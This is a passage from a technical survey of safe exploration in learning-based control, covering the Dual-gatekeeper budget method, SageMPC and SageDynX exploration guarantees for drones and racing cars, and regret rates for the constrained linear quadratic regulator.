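Optimism provably does not raise the expected cost for a system with one state that must reach its goal within two steps. The drone experiments compared seven values of p with the pessimistic controller over 113 simulated runs with different wind fields.

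| Minimum probability p | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (pessimistic) | 140.97 | 77.88 |
| 0.5 | 144.72 | 85.69 |
| 0.4 | 136.20 | 70.70 |
| 0.3 | 136.34 | 70.89 |
| 0.2 | 124.44 | 57.60 |
| 0.1 | 136.50 | 81.89 |
| 0.05 | 139.72 | 85.01 |
| 0.01 | 140.21 | 84.11 |

Only p = 0.2 clearly beat the pessimistic controller, with a mean cost about 12 per cent lower. With 113 runs, each mean has a standard error of 5 to 8, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. The result for 0.2 may also be partly due to chance, because the costs at 0.1 and 0.3 are almost equal and much closer to the pessimistic controller's. A designer would have to find a good value of p by simulation, much as with the weight γ.

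### Exploring within a budget

Dual-gatekeeper, the method of Naveed and colleagues, replaces the question of how much information is worth with a limit on how much the controller may spend on it. Each time it plans, it goes through these steps:

1. **Plan the task.** The controller computes the cheapest path to the goal for its best estimate of the parameters, which is the midpoint of the current parameter box.
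2. **Generate candidates.** For each of several durations, it computes an informative policy by solving the weighted problem above. It pairs this with a backup policy that continues the mission without deliberate exploration.
3. **Check safety.** It discards a pair unless both policies pass. For the quadrotor, the tube around the informative path must respect the constraints. It must also end inside the backup policy's tube, so that the drone can rejoin the mission.
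4. **Check the budget.** The price of an experiment is the predicted cost of the informative policy minus that of the backup policy over the same period, or zero if the difference is negative. The controller discards the pair if this price would take total spending above the budget.
5. **Rank the remainder.** A candidate of duration T gets the score e^(−λT) · Δ, where Δ is the predicted reduction in the average width of the parameter set. The controller carries out the informative policy with the highest score.
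6. **Update and repeat.** New measurements shrink the parameter set. If no experiment passed, the controller follows the shortest verified backup policy, or continues the previous plan if it cannot verify a new one.

The discount λ gives more weight to early learning, which benefits more of the mission. Suppose a two-second manoeuvre would reduce the width by 0.3 and a six-second one by 0.5. With λ = 0.1 per second, the longer manoeuvre has the larger discounted reduction, 0.27 against 0.25. With λ = 0.2, the shorter one does, 0.20 against 0.15.

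To predict Δ for racing, Naveed and colleagues draw parameters and disturbances at random, simulate the manoeuvre and average the reduction. For the quadrotor, they use a faster worst-case calculation based on the planned path. The worst-case calculation can underestimate the reduction. For the slider, it gives a remaining interval of width 0.4/|u|, although a single measurement always leaves at most 0.2/|u|. An input of 0.4 would therefore have a predicted reduction of zero at the start, even though it is certain to at least halve the interval.

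The budget limits the harm from a badly chosen γ, because an over-budget experiment fails the check however informative it is. The controller still ranks experiments by how much they reduce uncertainty, not by how much they would reduce future cost, so it can choose a measurement that leaves the rest of the mission unchanged. Naveed and colleagues list the effect of uncertainty on future cost as a topic for further work.

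### What the budget rule gained

In the quadrotor study, a simulated drone had to fly past obstacles to a goal. Its drag grew with the square of its speed, and the controller had only a range for the drag coefficient, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared four methods in three obstacle layouts. The table gives mission cost as a percentage of the cost without learning.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
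|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 70.85 | 78.20 | 78.24 |
| Weighted bonus | 91.26 | 81.52 | 80.84 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 64.13 | 77.72 | 77.19 |

Dual-gatekeeper had the lowest cost in all three scenarios, but passive learning achieved most of the same reduction. Dual-gatekeeper's advantage was 6.7 percentage points in the first scenario, 0.5 in the second and 1.1 in the third. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the two smaller differences would recur.

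The weighted bonus reduced uncertainty most in every scenario but performed worse than passive learning. In the first scenario, passive learning narrowed the drag interval from 1 to about 0.017, and the drone arrived after 10.8 seconds. The weighted bonus narrowed it to 0.0007, but the drone took 14.0 seconds, so the extra precision was worth much less than the time spent obtaining it.

Dual-gatekeeper used 0.00 of a budget of 16.88 in the first scenario, 0.81 of 12.98 in the second and 0.08 of 13.87 in the third. The drone may still have explored in the first scenario, because an experiment uses the budget only if the model predicts that it will cost more than the backup policy. Dual-gatekeeper used so little of its budget that the limit probably had little effect on the results. The safety check, the need to rejoin the mission and the preference for early learning may explain more of the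 difference.

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, with a budget for the whole mission of 110 per cent of the no-learning cost. The actual costs in two quadrotor studies were 82.5 and 81.3 per cent of the no-learning cost. The comparison did not include a passive learner, so it can't show how much of that saving required deliberate experiments.

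In the second of those studies, the planner ignored the constraints while generating informative paths for a drone in a narrow corridor. Many of those paths then failed the safety check. The drone narrowed the interval for one drag coefficient by 89 per cent but the other by only 34 per cent. The later version still ignores safety when generating paths.

### The racing study

The 2026 paper also tests Dual-gatekeeper on a simulated racing car whose tyre friction lay somewhere between 0.45 and 1.05. Without learning, the car took 244.85 seconds to complete a lap. The table shows the cost for each method that learned, again as a percentage of the cost without learning.

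| | Lap time (s) | Cost | Reduction in friction interval | Time spent on informative driving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 77.10 | 14.85 | 99.45% | none planned |
| Weighted bonus, γ = 0.1 | 80.40 | 16.45 | 99.65% | 73.80 |
| Weighted bonus, γ = 0.4 | 77.90 | 15.26 | 99.97% | 71.00 |
| Weighted bonus, γ = 2 | 81.55 | 16.88 | 99.99% | 76.45 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 76.40 | 14.53 | 99.95% | 10.50 |

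Learning cut the lap time by more than two thirds, and planned exploration cut it by at most another 0.7 seconds. With the weighted bonus, the car drove to gather information for almost the whole lap, long after it had measured its friction. With Dual-gatekeeper, it did so for 10.5 seconds and used 0.66 of its budget of 8.

Safety in this study was probabilistic. The controller simulated each candidate 1,000 times with random friction and disturbances, then computed an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. In a separate test, the researchers set the true friction to 0.45, the lowest value in the range, and varied the permitted failure rate.

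| Permitted failure rate | Simulated failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Outcome over eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.71% | no violation |
| 5% | 22 of 1,000 | 4.08% | tyre-force limit broken |
| 10% | 66 of 1,000 | 9.45% | tyre-force limit broken |

Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, and the researchers note that a nonzero tolerance allows some failures. But the test illustrates how a manoeuvre can pass a check against uniformly drawn friction values and still fail on the slipperiest road. Deliberate experiments push the car harder than the task does, so a strict tolerance or a check against every friction value is better for them.

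### When active exploration pays

The longer the remaining task, the more time the controller has to make up for the performance it loses during an experiment. The slider, for example, needed about 1,200 steps near the centre to make up for one strong push. The quadrotor flights with learning lasted 10 to 14 seconds, and the racing results cover a single lap, so neither left much time to benefit from an early experiment. A car driving fifty laps on the same tyres could justify a larger initial loss if the friction stays the same.

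Exploration is worthwhile only if the uncertainty also affects the best plan. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) points out that reducing a model's uncertainty does not necessarily improve control, and proposes seeking only information relevant to the task. In flights by Faessler and colleagues, drag made no difference to tracking below 0.5 m/s, so a drone that inspects walls at such speeds gains nothing from measuring drag precisely. To estimate how much exploration could help at most, an engineer can plan the task twice, once with the current model set and once as if the parameters were known. If the two control costs are close, passive learning is enough.

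Active exploration is most useful when the data from the task reveal little about the dynamics. In the quadrotor and racing studies, passive learning removed between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent of the uncertainty, so deliberate experiments could add little. They help more when the system will later need knowledge that its current task doesn't supply. For example, a drone that hovers for ten minutes before a fast flight home could first make a short, verified dash to measure its drag, then plan the return with smaller safety margins.

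## Proving that exploration ends with enough knowledge

An information bonus or an exploration budget encourages a controller to learn, but neither guarantees that it will learn enough. The controller might stop while much better policies remain unverified, or keep experimenting for as long as it operates. A proof that rules out both must limit the number of experiments and establish what the controller can do once they end. The proof for OPAX does not cover safety. Prajapat and colleagues proved a result that does, for robots with known dynamics and unknown hazards, and later extended the argument to unknown dynamics.

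### Counting informative measurements

Their first algorithm, SageMPC, has to learn a constraint function q(x), which is negative wherever the robot must not go, such as inside an obstacle. A Gaussian process fitted to noisy measurements of q gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) at every state. The confidence width is w(x) = u(x) − l(x). The robot takes a measurement only where

l(x) ≥ 0 and w(x) ≥ ε

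The first condition means that the state is safe even if q is as low as the data allow. The second excludes measurements that would add little. Exploration ends when the robot can't safely reach, and return from, any state that meets both conditions.

The second condition also limits the number of measurements. Let wᵢ be the width at the location of measurement i, just before the robot takes it, and let sᵢ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian process there. The kernel is scaled so that sᵢ is at most 1.

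1. Every wᵢ is at least ε, so after n measurements n·ε² ≤ w₁² + … + wₙ².
2. The width is at most 2·√β·sᵢ, where √β is the multiplier for the confidence band. Each wᵢ² is therefore at most 4·β·sᵢ².
3. If the noise has standard deviation σ, measurement i provides ½·ln(1 + sᵢ²/σ²) units of information about q. Because sᵢ² is between 0 and 1, it is at most ln(1 + sᵢ²/σ²) / ln(1 + 1/σ²).
4. Adding these up gives

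n·ε² ≤ w₁² + … + wₙ² ≤ C·βₙ·γₙ, with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

The information capacity γₙ is the most information the robot could get from any n measurements. If σ and ε are both 0.1, C is 1.73 and n is at most 173·βₙ·γₙ.

Since βₙ and γₙ also grow with n, this is a limit only if their product grows more slowly than n. It does for common kernels on a bounded region, because measurements become increasingly redundant. For example, if q has the same unknown value everywhere, with a magnitude of at most 1, the first measurement provides 2.31 units of information and the tenth only 0.05.

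This simple case also shows how loose the bound can be. For SageMPC, the multiplier is √βₙ = B + 4σ·√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/p)), where B limits the norm of q and p is the permitted failure probability. With B = 1 and p = 0.01, the width falls below 0.1 after 20 measurements, but the bound allows about 6,700. Most of the gap comes from step 3, which overestimates small variances by a factor of up to 22. The bound is enough to prove that exploration ends, but it is too loose to estimate how long a test will take.

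SageMPC builds on safe Bayesian optimisation, which researchers had already extended to robots that move between the points of a grid. Those methods always measure at the point of greatest width, which could send a real robot back and forth across the whole space. The derivation above only requires a width of at least ε, so the robot can measure at any convenient point that meets this condition. The bound also doesn't depend on how finely the space is divided.

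### From a limited number to complete exploration

Prajapat and colleagues also prove that SageMPC explores enough before stopping, since even a robot that never moved would take a limited number of measurements. When SageMPC stops, it has verified every state that the robot could reach and return from within its planning horizon while keeping q at or above ε.

Suppose, for contradiction, that exploration has ended and one such state is still unverified. The path to that state starts in the safe set, which the robot has already verified, so the path must cross the edge of the verified region. At that edge the lower bound l is zero, and the upper bound u is at least ε because the true q is at least ε all along the path. The width u − l is therefore at least ε there, and the robot could have safely taken a measurement at that point, so exploration had not ended.

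This argument works only if the robot can approach the edge and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction and has an obstacle in its path. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can't avoid hitting it. They exclude such systems by assumption. They show that the assumption holds for systems that can move a short way in any direction, which include many cars and drones.

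Full exploration is wasteful if the robot only has to reach a goal. In that case, SageMPC computes two destinations after each measurement: the best one that might be safe according to the upper bound, and the best one that is certainly safe according to the lower bound. It stops exploring when the certainly safe destination is at least as good as the possibly safe one. Otherwise, it measures at an informative place near the possibly safe destination.

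The researchers tested three versions of the method on a simulated wheeled robot, with 40 runs each in ten random environments. All versions explored everything they could safely reach and never entered an unsafe area. Replanning after each measurement was faster than returning to the safe set first. However, the researchers fixed β at 3 instead of using the formula, so the experiments did not test the guarantee.

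### Sets of policies

If the dynamics are unknown, a robot can't be sure of reaching the state where it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues address this in SageDynX, their method for learning dynamics without resets, by asking which policies are safe instead of which states. They define three sets, each containing policies that last H steps and end in the safe set:

- The pessimistic set contains policies that satisfy the constraints under every model in the model set.
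- The true set contains policies that satisfy them under the real dynamics.
- The optimistic set contains policies that satisfy them under at least one model in the model set.

All three definitions require safety for every permitted noise value. If the model set contains the real dynamics, the pessimistic set lies inside the true set, which lies inside the optimistic set.

For example, a policy for the slider might make one push from the centre and then let the backup controller return the slider to the safe set. At the start, the pessimistic set allows pushes of up to 0.6 and the optimistic set up to 1, the input limit. After the two experiments in the worked example, these limits are 0.783 and 0.947. The true limit is 0.9 throughout, but the controller has only these lower and upper bounds on it.

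Exploration is complete when the pessimistic set contains every policy in the true set that keeps a margin of ε from all the constraints and is connected to the policies already verified as safe. Two policies are connected if one can be changed continuously into the other without passing through an unsafe policy.

### Why a missed target still provides information

The basic algorithm uses the rule described earlier to look for a policy in the pessimistic set that is informative under at least one model, with ε_d as the threshold for the confidence width. It runs that policy for the whole horizon, updates the model set with all recorded states, and repeats until no such policy exists.

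The model that predicted the informative state may be wrong, so the system may end up somewhere else. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the system still passes through states where the width is large, because the width changes gradually from one state to the next. If the real path strays far from the predicted one, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the real path, and the system has just taken a measurement there. Either way, the system takes at least one measurement where the width is at least ε_c, a smaller threshold.

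The same reasoning determines how large ε_d must be. Suppose every width along the real path were below ε_c. Let L be the factor by which the dynamics under the policy can multiply the distance between two states in one step, L_w the rate at which the width can change with the state, and η the largest possible noise. The gap between the predicted and real paths then satisfies

next gap < (L + L_w)·gap + ε_c + η

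After at most H steps, the gap would be less than (ε_c + η)·S, where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1). The width at the predicted state could exceed the width at the real one by at most L_w times that gap. So if the planner requires

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η)

there is a contradiction, and the real path must contain a measurement with a width of at least ε_c.

The counting argument from SageMPC now applies, with the threshold changed to ε_c and the constant to C₁ = 8H / ln(1 + H/σ²). The constant changes because the model is updated only once per run and only one measurement in each run is certain to be informative. With σ = 0.1, C₁ is 21 for H = 20 and 1.73, as before, for H = 1.

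Prajapat and colleagues' first theorem combines these results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at every time step, and exploration ends after a limited number of runs. By then, the pessimistic set contains every connected policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε. If such a policy starts elsewhere in the safe set, the controller may need a few extra steps to reach its starting point. The H in these formulas includes those steps.

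### What a long horizon costs

The thresholds depend heavily on whether L + L_w is above or below 1. The table gives ε_d for a measurement threshold of 0.01, with L_w = 0.1 and no noise.

| Horizon | L + L_w = 0.9 | L + L_w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| 20 steps | 0.019 | 0.197 |
| 31 steps | 0.020 | 1.43 |

When small differences shrink over time, a longer horizon has almost no effect. When they grow, a longer horizon means the planner has to look for greater uncertainty to be sure of learning anything. Eventually there may be no safe plan that reaches a state that uncertain, and exploration then stops even though the model is still poor.

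The margin ε in the theorem is even larger, because errors accumulate again when the controller predicts where a policy will lead. Without noise, and if the policy's inputs change no faster than the state, ε has to exceed 4·S·ε_d. For the 20-step horizon, this bound is 0.66 in the first column and 147 in the second. If these numbers are in metres, the first guarantee covers policies that stay at least 66 centimetres from every obstacle, and the second is useless because it requires a distance of 147 metres.

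The margin shrinks in proportion to the measurement threshold ε_c, but the limit on the number of runs grows as 1/ε_c². Reducing the margin from 0.66 to 0.1 would require lowering ε_c to 0.0015, which would multiply that limit by more than 40.

Noise sets a minimum margin that more data cannot lower. With L = 0.8, L_w = 0.1 and noise of up to 0.01, the formula gives a margin of at least about 0.46 over 20 steps. This is a worst-case figure, so a real system may do much better. Designers still have a strong reason to use feedback that makes small differences shrink, and to avoid a longer horizon than the task needs.

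Other researchers have proved bounds that grow only polynomially with the horizon, but for learning without constraints. Prajapat and colleagues attribute the difference from their own bound to assumptions. In the linear case, the other bounds require a stabilising policy, and theirs also grows polynomially for such a policy.

### Stopping when the task is good enough

The basic algorithm learns about every policy it can safely run, including many that are irrelevant to the task. SageDynX adds a test that can end exploration much earlier. It solves two planning problems, using rewards instead of costs:

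- The optimistic problem finds the highest reward that any policy in the optimistic set could earn under any model in the model set, from any starting state in the safe set. No connected policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε can earn more.
- The pessimistic problem finds the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. It takes the reward predicted by the average model and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty along the path.

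If the optimistic and pessimistic values are close enough, the controller returns to the safe set, moves to the best starting state and runs the pessimistic policy. For example, if the permitted gap is 5, exploration continues while the optimistic value is 100 and the pessimistic value is 70. If new data lower the optimistic value to 97 and raise the pessimistic value to 93, exploration stops, because further learning could improve the reward by at most 4. Large parts of the dynamics may still be unknown then.

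The permitted gap is 3·L_r·ε_d·(L₀ + … + L_(H−1)), where L_r is the rate at which the reward can change with the state and L_h stands for 1 + L + … + L^(h−1). If the reward falls by 1 for each metre of tracking error, the first 20-step threshold in the table permits a gap equivalent to an average error of 21 centimetres per step. The second permits 11 metres per step, so almost any policy would pass the test.

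If the test fails, SageDynX looks for a safe plan that reaches an informative state and also helps with the task, for example by staying near the optimistic path. It follows this plan only until it has collected an informative measurement, then updates the model set and replans. If it finds no informative state from its new position, it follows its previous plan back to the safe set and searches again. This second search must succeed, because otherwise the stopping test would already have passed. Prajapat and colleagues report that returning to the safe set is rarely necessary in practice.

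Their second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every planning problem has a solution, the system stays safe, and exploration ends within the same limit as before. The final policy's reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best that a controller with perfect knowledge could earn using the connected policies. In the worst case, SageDynX has to learn as much as the basic algorithm, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will finish sooner.

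Unlike the first theorem, this one requires the controller's model of the dynamics to be accurate to within ε_c inside the safe set before exploration begins. For a drone with a safe set around hover, an engineer could collect the necessary data in advance. The requirement is harder to meet with a large safe set, because the model must be that accurate for every permitted input there, including aggressive ones.

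### The fewest measurements any method could need

The bounds are large partly because the problem is hard. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit using a system whose next state depends only on the input and whose reward equals the state. Learning to control this system is the same as finding the highest point of an unknown function from noisy trials, and other researchers had already proved a minimum number of trials for that problem. Any method with a similar guarantee for unknown dynamics therefore needs at least that many.

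For the squared exponential kernel and n state variables, the two results grow as follows when ε becomes small:

- minimum for any method: (σ²/ε²)·(ln(B/ε))^(n/2)
- sufficient for SageDynX: (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2n)

Both results contain 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes at least about four times as many measurements, whatever the method. They differ only in the power of the logarithm, so the researchers describe the method as close to optimal for this kernel. But this difference matters more as the number of state variables grows. With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and all other constants left out, the logarithmic terms differ by a factor of about 10 for one state variable and about 9,500 for four. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the gap between the two results is larger.

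Either result could be far from what a particular system needs, so this comparison does not imply that SageDynX takes 9,500 times too many measurements on a car. Prajapat and colleagues note that tighter upper bounds may exist for special classes of systems.

### The drone and car simulations

The researchers compared SageDynX with two other controllers on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car. One learned only from the initial data. The other explored for a fixed period, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, and then used what it had learned to perform the task. This second controller resembles ActSafe, a reinforcement learning method, but does not use resets.

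The drone had six state variables and flew in a vertical plane in a constant wind, following a heart-shaped path. The car had four state variables and had to follow a reference line between the edges of an elliptical track. Regret was the distance, summed over time, from the position of a controller that knew the dynamics exactly. Over ten random seeds for each task, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth of the baselines'. SageDynX strayed from the best path at first, while it gathered data, and then converged towards it.

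The planning time for the car, 32.0 ± 7.7 milliseconds, was usually well within its time step of 60 milliseconds.

The comparison with the two-stage controller depends partly on the length of that controller's exploration phase, which the researchers chose in advance. A shorter phase might have reduced the controller's regret. The simulations still support the main idea behind SageDynX, which is to learn near the path the task requires.

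The experiments are weaker evidence for the safety guarantee. The researchers observed no constraint violations in either task, but they left out the constraint tightening that the theory requires and adjusted the number of sampled models until the predictions seemed reliable. They used 15 samples in both tasks, which the theory's formula links to a failure probability of 1 per cent only if each sample has about a 30 per cent chance of being close to the true dynamics everywhere. The controller also planned fixed input sequences instead of feedback policies, so it relied on replanning to correct errors.

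### Policies and time spans outside the guarantee

The connectedness condition excludes some safe policies. Suppose a drone can reverse direction either by banking gently or by flipping over, but every manoeuvre in between loses too much height. The drone can't progress safely from banking to flipping through slightly bolder turns. Prajapat and colleagues say that a controller cannot discover such a policy by running only safe ones. A model with few unknown parameters may be an exception, because data from gentle turns could determine all the parameters and so show that the flip is safe before the drone tries it.

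The safety guarantee covers all time steps, but the performance guarantee covers only the horizon of H steps. In the drone simulation, H is 31 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 3.1 seconds of flight. The benchmark policy must also end in the safe set within its horizon, so a controller can nearly match the benchmark and still fly a much slower lap than the best possible one. The researchers expect a performance guarantee for unlimited time to need more advanced mathematical tools.

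Prajapat and colleagues suggest making plans less cautious by replacing the strict limit on the noise with a probabilistic prediction. This would also weaken the safety guarantee.

### Learning the noise, with resets

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) drops the limit on noise but requires resets. It covers stochastic differential equations, which describe a system that moves continuously under both its input and random disturbances. The method doesn't require knowing the average motion or the strength of the disturbances, and the disturbances may depend on the state, as when a drone crosses a patch of turbulent air.

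Their method, which also descends from safe Bayesian optimisation, chooses among controls described by a few numbers, such as a sequence of directions. It runs each chosen control many times from the same distribution of starting states. From the recorded paths, it estimates where the system will be at each moment, the probability that it will be safe, and the probability that it will end in a region from which it can be reset. It then tries the control with the most uncertain estimates among those whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Exploration stops when the greatest remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold.

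Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a limited number of iterations, and that the estimates are then accurate for every control the method has certified. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the number of iterations N grows no faster than the cube of the required accuracy, so making the threshold ten times smaller could take 1,000 times as many iterations. Running each control on the order of N³ times is enough. Ignoring constants, that is a billion runs per control for 1,000 iterations, which only a simulator could provide.

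The safety condition applies to each moment separately, so it is weaker than SageDynX's guarantee over all times. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also don't analyse how large the certified set will be when exploration ends. Their theorem guarantees accurate knowledge of the controls in that set, but many other safe controls could remain uncertified.

In their simulation, a vehicle moved in a square with strong disturbances near one point and had to end each run near the centre. After 1,000 iterations, the researchers compared predicted and simulated safety probabilities for 1,000 randomly chosen controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 when the method had to keep the probabilities of safety and reset above 90 per cent, and 0.0023 when it had no such requirement. Most of the randomly chosen controls were probably outside the certified set, so the large error doesn't contradict the theorem. The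 method had no data near those controls, and this kind of regression predicts values close to zero where it has no data, so it would treat them as unsafe.

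## How safety affects learning speed in linear systems

The bounds for nonlinear systems are too loose to show how much safety slows learning. Linear systems with quadratic costs allow a much sharper comparison, because researchers know the best rate any learning controller can achieve on them without constraints.

### The linear quadratic regulator and regret

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu for a system of the form

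x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, R sets the penalty for using large inputs, and w is random noise. If there are no constraints and A and B are known, the best controller is u = −K·x, and a standard formula gives K. In the learning problem, A and B are unknown at the start.

Regret over T steps is the total cost of the learning controller minus T·J, where J is the average cost per step of a benchmark controller that knows A and B. The benchmark must also satisfy the constraints, so regret measures the extra cost of not knowing A and B and excludes the cost of the constraints.

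Theorists mostly study how fast regret grows with the number of steps, T. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes a million steps in about five and a half hours. Over that many steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, T^(2/3) regret is 10,000 and √T regret is 1,000, or an average of 0.01 and 0.001 per step. Over a thousand steps, the two differ only by a factor of about three, so an algorithm with T^(2/3) regret but a smaller constant could have lower regret for a long time.

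### The rate without constraints

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved in 2011 that regret of order √T is possible without constraints. Ziemann and Sandberg later proved that no algorithm can do better in general, according to *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024). Certainty equivalence is enough to achieve this rate.

The slider shows where the square root comes from. Suppose its motor strength is 1 and each step costs x² + u². Under u = −K·x, the average cost, in multiples of the noise variance, is

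(1 + K²) / (2K − K²)

The lowest cost is 1.618, at K = 0.618. An error of 0.01 in K adds 0.0003 to the cost, and an error of 0.001 adds 0.000003. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error.

A controller that always applied u = −K·x could not identify A and B separately, so it adds random noise of size η to its inputs. The noise costs about η² per step. After T steps, the error in the model is about 1/(η·√T), and the cost per step of that error is about its square. Over T steps, the total is roughly

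T·η² + 1/η²

This is lowest at η = T^(−1/4), where each term equals √T.

### Why a safety margin costs more

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, added limits on the state and input. Their method adds bounded noise to a safe controller's input, estimates A and B, and designs a final controller from the estimates. With a controller of the form u = K·x, future states depend on powers of A + B·K, so a simple limit on the state becomes a complicated condition on K. Instead of choosing K directly, Dean and colleagues choose how strongly the state and input should respond to each past disturbance. This makes the limits easy to optimise over, and they widen the margins to allow for errors in A and B.

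*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that improves the controller while it is still learning, without resets. The method provably has regret of order T^(2/3) relative to the best safe linear controller. Switching directly between two safe controllers can break a constraint, because the state still reflects the first one's actions. The method therefore moves gradually from one to the other, through a third controller that is safe under both the old and the new model estimates.

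To see why constraints raise the cost of learning, suppose the slider must stay within 0.125 of the centre and the noise never exceeds 0.1. Under u = −K·x, the slider can get as far as 0.1/K from the centre, so K must be at least 0.8. The average cost rises to 1.708. The constraint causes this increase, which does not count as regret.

If the controller also injects noise of up to η, the slider can reach (0.1 + η)/K, and K must be at least 0.8 + 8η. The table shows the extra cost if both kinds of noise are uniform.

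| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the larger K | 0.092 | 0.0078 |
| Extra cost of the injected noise itself | 0.028 | 0.0003 |

Reducing η tenfold cuts the cost of the injected noise by a factor of about 100, but the cost of the safety margin by a factor of only about 12. At K = 0.8 the cost curve is no longer flat, so a small increase in K raises the cost roughly in proportion. Model errors have the same effect because they also require a margin.

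Li and colleagues bound the loss per step by roughly η plus the model error. If the controller injects noise all the time, its total regret is about

T·η + √T/η

The best choice is again η = T^(−1/4), but each term is now T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps. Li and colleagues improve on this by separating exploration from exploitation. If the controller explores for n steps with noise of a fixed size, each of those steps adds a constant amount to the total, and the model error afterwards is about 1/√n. The total is then about n + T/√n. With n = T^(2/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3). In a million-step episode, the controller would explore for about 10,000 steps and inject no noise afterwards.

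The same arithmetic probably explains why later papers credit Dean and colleagues with T^(2/3) regret, although the original guarantee is about the quality of the final controller.

### When a constraint supplies the excitation

The T^(2/3) result is an upper bound, so a better algorithm or proof might still achieve √T. Schiffer and Janson showed that this is possible for systems with one state and one input:

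x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

The safety constraint limits the expected next position, a·x + b·u, at every step. If the noise is bounded, this is equivalent to a strict limit on the position itself. If the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the constraint is weaker than a strict limit, which no controller could guarantee. The learning controller starts with a known range for a and b and an initial controller that is safe by a small margin.

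The benchmark is a truncated linear controller. It applies u = −K·x where that is safe, and otherwise applies the input that puts the expected next position on the limit. For the slider, noise can shift the position by up to 0.1, so the expected next position must be within 0.025 of the centre. With K = 0.618, the controller follows the linear rule up to about 0.065 from the centre and applies a stronger input beyond that. At x = 0.1, it applies −0.075 instead of the linear rule's −0.062.

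This bend in the controller provides the excitation needed to learn a and b when both are unknown. While the controller follows the linear rule, its measurements determine only a − 0.618·b. At x = 0.1, where it pushes harder for safety, the measurement gives a − 0.75·b, and the difference between the two gives b. With uniform noise, safety requires this harder push on about 35 per cent of steps, so the controller can learn both parameters without injected noise.

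Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". The model error after t steps is about 1/√t, whereas the injected noise in the unconstrained calculation leaves an error of about T^(−1/4) after T steps. Errors still add more regret under a constraint, in proportion to their size, but they shrink fast enough to compensate. Adding up 1/√t over T steps gives about 2·√T, so the constraint speeds up learning of the dynamics without improving on the unconstrained regret rate.

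### How much noise the argument needs

Free exploration requires the system to reach the bend often. Schiffer and Janson (2024) assume that even when the expected position is at one limit, the noise has at least a fixed probability of carrying the system past the bend on the other side. For the slider, that takes a disturbance of about 0.09, which has a nearly 5 per cent chance under uniform noise. Normally distributed noise always meets this condition if the limits stay fixed as T grows. The 2024 result covers a broad class of truncated controllers. When the condition fails, the proven rate is only T^(2/3). In both cases the noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large disturbances are at least as rare as under some normal distribution.

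A sequel with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025), removes the condition for truncated linear controllers. The algorithm explores for about √T steps, then compares the noise with the limits:

- If the noise often carries the system past the bend, the algorithm relies on free exploration and keeps updating its model.
- If the noise can barely carry it there, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimated model and corrects unsafe inputs. It needs a correction on at most about T^(−1/4) of steps, and each one costs about T^(−1/4), so the total is about √T.

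For example, a slider limit of 0.16 would affect the controller only beyond 0.157, leaving the problem almost unconstrained. With a limit of 0.125, the bend always matters. The difficult cases for the earlier proof were in between, where the constraint mattered too much to ignore but too rarely to provide reliable information.

These results describe what happens as T becomes very large. One lemma in the 2025 proof requires the model error to be below 1/(log T)⁴⁶. With natural logarithms, an error of T^(−1/4) meets this requirement only when T exceeds roughly 10⁵⁷⁰. The researchers probably chose the exponent for convenience, and the algorithm may work well for much smaller T. However, the theorem does not predict its regret over a million steps.

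### Low regret against a poor controller

A regret rate means little if the benchmark performs badly. Dean et al. and Li et al. both measure regret against linear controllers, which must respond equally strongly on both sides of the target. If the slider had to stay within 0.125 of the centre on the right but could move freely to the left, a linear controller would still need K ≥ 0.8 on both sides, whereas a truncated controller could push harder only on the right.

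The difference is greatest with unbounded noise. Suppose a and b are both 1, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the expected next position must stay between −5 and 5. Any linear controller with K other than 1 will eventually be unsafe, because a large enough disturbance will move the slider so far that the controller's push is too weak or too strong to keep the expected next position within the limits. The only safe linear controller is K = 1, which has an average cost of 2. The truncated controller with K = 0.618 almost never reaches the limits and has an average cost of about 1.618. Over a million steps, a learner with zero regret against the linear benchmark could still incur about 382,000 more in total cost than the truncated controller, which is far more than the gap between the two regret rates, 10,000 and 1,000.

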